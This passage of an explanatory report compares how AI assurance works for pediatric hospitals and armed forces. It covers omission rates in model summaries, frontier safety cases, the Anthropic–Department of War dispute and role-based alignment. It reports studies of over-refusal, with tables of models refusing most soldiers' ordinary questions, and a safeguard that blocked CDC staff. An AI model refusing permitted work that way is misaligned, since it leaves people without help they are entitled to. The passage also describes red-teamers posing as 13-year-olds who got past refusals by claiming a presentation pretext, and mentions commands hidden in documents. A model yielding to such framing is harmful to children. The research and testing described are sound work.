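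Letting manufacturers choose their notified body causes a similar problem, because they can look for the most lenient one. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

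That case suggests that a weak judge does less damage when others can see the results. Any doctor can read the FiO2-C paper and dispute its conclusions, but few people outside the department can read a classified weapon test. A hospital that receives an assurance case from a defense program should therefore find out who could have refused it, whether anyone could overrule a refusal, and how much of the evidence its own doctors may see.

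## General-purpose AI models used by hospitals and armed forces

A hospital and a defense program may use the same general-purpose AI model, whereas a hospital that borrows an assurance case from a defense program knows that the two systems differ. A large language model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and write software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that US defense agencies have used Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, since 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was using the commercial version in 2025.

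A language model could easily be used alongside either running example, though neither needs one. A hospital might use a model to summarize the oxygen controller's overnight log for the morning nurse, and an army might use the same model to summarize reports about traffic in the area where a commander may launch the weapon.

### What a developer's tests can show

Before release, the developer could measure how often the model leaves an important fact out of a summary. Suppose it omits one in 200. If the infant's log contains 40 important facts and the omissions are independent, the chance that the summary misses at least one is

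1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

For an army summary of 400 facts, the chance is about 87%. The omission rate also doesn't show what an omission would cause. The nurse can scroll back through the log, but the commander may never learn that one report mentioned refugees. Each user therefore has to add evidence that the developer can't supply:

| The developer shows that the model | The hospital must add | The army must add |
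|---|---|---|
| Omits one important fact in 200 | Which omissions could injure an infant, and whether staff would notice | Which omissions could make an attack unlawful, and whether the commander would notice |
| Usually ignores commands hidden in documents | Who can add text to a patient's record | Whether an enemy can plant false reports |
| Does well on medical or military exam questions | Results for the age groups on this ward | Results for this theater and its rules of engagement |

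There is often no single correct summary to compare a model's summary with. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that teams then tend to compare the model with people or older software that nobody certified. A model that does no worse than an exhausted nurse may still not be good enough.

Evidence about one use of an AI system may not carry over to another, even within one defense department. Courtney imagines that the US Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and that the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. Some repetition is sensible because ships aren't aircraft, but each service also sets its own rules about sample sizes and statistical methods for comparable risks.

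Courtney adds that approval to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months or longer, far beyond the department's 30-day target for new models. Officials trying to meet that target will be tempted to rely on the developer's general evaluation, because it may be the only one finished in time.

Lee and colleagues point out that a company can also update a model without its customers' control. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may therefore be running a different version from the one it tested. The US military is better protected against this. The court order treats as undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on the department's systems, and that the department and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it.

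### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have started to adopt the safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. A common form is the inability argument. The developer picks a dangerous task, such as planning a new kind of cyberattack, and gives the model tests that any system capable of the task should pass. If the model fails them, the developer concludes that it can't do the task. The argument depends on testers trying hard to get the model's best performance, and the developer must repeat it for each more capable model.

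*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI models use the name but leave out much of the established practice. According to the paper, aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one step among many. Frontier safety cases concentrate on release and rely mostly on testers having found nothing wrong. They include little about earlier choices, such as changing the training to limit a dangerous ability, or about the years between release and retirement. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks with evidence, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim.

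The criticism is fair, and developers could act on some of it now, for example by recording what dangerous material they removed from the training data and why. But nobody can trace a language model's behavior to design choices the way an engine's designers can explain the shape of each blade. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, so the safety case has to change as testing reveals more. A language model's safety case will probably have to rely more on tests than an engine's does, however careful the earlier decisions were.

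Even with better engineering, inability arguments would be a problem for hospitals and armies. These arguments show that a model can't do something harmful, but a nurse needs evidence that the model can read a log. The sectors also disagree about which abilities are harmful. According to the court order, Anthropic's policy for the military's use of Claude permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Skill at planning cyberattacks would count against a model in a general safety case, but the military might list it as a requirement.

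### Refusals of military questions

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and most buyers would want them to. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured what this means for soldiers. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers realistically and commonly ask, but that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models and used software, including another language model, to classify the replies. Here are some of the results:

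| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

Newer models did not consistently answer more questions than older ones. GPT-5.2 answered fewer than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Settings also affected how many questions a model answered. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% with its reasoning mode off but only 16.6% with it on, so an army that tested the model in one mode would know little about how often it answers in the other.

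The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. But they also report that the company's own 20B model, tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the questions, almost as many as the OpenAI model it is based on (97.0%). Teaching a model about a sector evidently doesn't ensure that it behaves as the sector needs.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. DeepSeek R1, the most willing model in the other study, refused questions in nine of the twelve categories in *ARMOR 2025*. Some of those may not have been real refusals, because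 the researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

The two studies are compatible because they chose their questions in opposite ways. The veterans looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violent wording to avoid setting off safety filters. If one in 100 of a soldier's questions were like the veterans', a model that refused 95% of those and nothing else would refuse only about 1% overall, though that 1% might include the question that matters most in an emergency.

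High accuracy on *ARMOR 2025* is also weaker evidence than it looks. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule. A model can choose that option by recognizing the rule, even if it can't judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Neither study covers the latest models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. These models' refusal rates don't appear to be public.

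### Pediatric medicine and child users

The best-known pediatric test is badly out of date. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies*, Barile, Margolis and colleagues (2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 100 difficult cases from medical journals. Doctors judged 83 of its diagnoses wrong, including 11 that were related to the right answer but too broad. One patient was a teenager with autism who had a rash and painful joints. ChatGPT suggested an immune disorder that affects the blood, but the teenager had scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency that can result from the restricted diets of some autistic children.

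Models have improved since then. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o scored 32% on it, and the later o3 scored 60%. Current models are stronger still, so the 83% figure is not a reliable description of them.

HealthBench covers all of medicine, so a higher overall score doesn't show how much a model has improved for infants. Bahaj and Ghogho (2025) sorted the 3,417 text questions in *PediatricsMQA* into seven stages of development, from before birth to adolescence. The openly available models they tested did much worse on questions about the youngest groups. A hospital would need the same breakdown for the model it plans to use.

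Children also use these models on their own. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Sometimes ChatGPT refused at first but answered when the researcher said the information was for a presentation. The researchers then sent 60 prompts repeatedly to OpenAI's model through its developer interface and classified 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful.

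Like the veterans, the group chose prompts likely to expose a problem, so 53% is not the rate for children's ordinary conversations. It published the report the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. These measures should help, although the estimate will sometimes be wrong. They also don't automatically cover products that other companies build on the same model.

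### One question from three people

A single rule about dangerous requests can therefore be too strict for a soldier and too lax for a child. Adjusting the rule doesn't fix this. Suppose a filter gives each question a risk score r, based only on its wording, and refuses when

r > t

for some threshold t. Now suppose three people ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous: an army medic, the mother of a toddler who has just swallowed some tablets, and a distressed 13-year-old. The wording is the same, so r is the same. No value of t allows the filter to answer the medic and the mother but respond differently to the 13-year-old. It needs to know something about who is asking, or about the setting in which the developer or hospital has put the model.

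The CDC had this problem in 2025, when a general safeguard made its commercial version of Claude refuse some prompts from staff working to protect public health. According to the court order, Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

Permitting every lawful request would be just as crude. Explaining how to silence an insulin pump's alarms is lawful, and a repair technician may need to know. But a 12-year-old who wants to silence them during a math lesson should get a different reply, perhaps a suggestion to ask her doctor whether the alarms can vibrate instead.

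### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the Department of War demanded that Anthropic accept the wording "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court accepted in its order that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contract terms and could not directly see how the department used its model.

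Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It presented its limits on these uses as part of its purpose, but accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

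The department held that no company should have a veto over lawful operations. Its spokesman denied that it wanted mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The disagreement was therefore largely about who should decide. Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company is free to decline government business but that its control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on it.

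Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department and wrote the memo that called Anthropic a security threat. Whoever holds that post is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designations followed under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

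- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defense work.

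On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear it, based on three earlier cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

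Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Washington court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The refusal rates of public models give this worry some support. However, the Pentagon was using a separate version, Claude Gov, with a safeguard that could record risk scores but not intervene. Tests of the commercial Claude are therefore poor evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse.

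At a hearing in May, two of the judges called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model, and Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. These shared properties are a good reason to test every model, but they can't show that one company is more dangerous than its rivals.

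Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon. In an assurance case, Anthropic's limit would go in the context box, because the company was not prepared to claim that its model was safe for that use. The department may remove the limit, but then it has to produce the missing safety evidence itself. Its testers would be well placed to produce it, since Anthropic never saw how the military used the model.

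Improvements in Claude would also affect the arguments for the two limits differently. If tests showed that a later version could recognize military vehicles more reliably than soldiers do, much of the technical case against using it in weapons would disappear. Most of the case for the limit on mass surveillance would grow stronger, because a more capable model would make such surveillance easier.

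### Two current designs

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to decide how one model should behave for very different users, and their latest designs handle this at different points.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out five values for OpenAI's models. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The October revision removed much of the detailed style guidance because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions don't cover.

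Values this general can suit both a hospital ward and an army office only because the model has to work out what they mean in each. On the ward, "human intent" could mean the intent of the nurse, the parents or the 12-year-old. For the army, "harm minimization" raises the old question of whether the enemy crew's deaths count. A hospital can settle some of these questions in its instructions to the model. It would then need to test the model with those instructions in place, particularly in cases they don't mention.

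Anthropic relies more on controlling who has access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The painkiller example shows why this is useful, since Anthropic can check who an applicant is and a filter can't establish that from the wording of a question.

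Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, tests of its knowledge could support claims about both products, but each set of safeguards needs its own tests because it changes which questions get an answer. A children's hospital might find that Fable explains asthma well but refuses a question about a dangerous virus. The products are divided by field of work, so a laboratory's access to Mythos would show that it had a good reason to study viruses, but not whether the model was suitable for a child or a weapon.

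### Norms for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a philosophical reason to adapt a model's behavior to its job. Much research on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people want, aims for a model that satisfies its user's preferences, or some combination of everybody's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor target for AI alignment, even with one person. People's choices depend on values and reasons that a ranking of options leaves out, and some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. Combining many people's preferences is even harder because they want different things from AI. The researchers propose instead that each system meet the standards of its social role, as negotiated by the people affected.

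A good pediatric nurse follows professional standards for when to listen to the parents, when to call a doctor and when to report a danger to the child, rather than simply doing what a parent or most people in the country would prefer. An AI model could follow similar standards when it helps on the ward, and the same model could follow a military lawyer's standards when it works in an army's legal office. An assurance team could then test each role separately, against standards more definite than "helpful" or "harmless".

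The main objection is that a role can be badly defined. An army could define a good "targeting assistant" as one that finds as many trucks as possible, without accounting for the risk to farmers. A company could define a good "companion" for teenagers as one that keeps them talking. A model would do more harm by performing either role well than by performing it badly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this, because their condition rules out any role that the affected people would reject. This would help with the companion, because parents, teenagers and doctors can help set its standards. It helps much less with the targeting assistant, because the enemy crew would reject any version of the role, just as they would reject the weapon under PRAISE. Someone outside the army would need the power to refuse the role's definition, as a lawyer can if the law forbids it.

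Roles can also overlap. Army field hospitals sometimes treat local children, and a model that advises the staff there would be both a military and a pediatric assistant. If a wounded soldier and a six-year-old need the same ventilator, the two roles could lead to different answers, as the military and civilian triage rules did. The army should decide which role takes priority before it installs the model, and the staff should test the model on that case.
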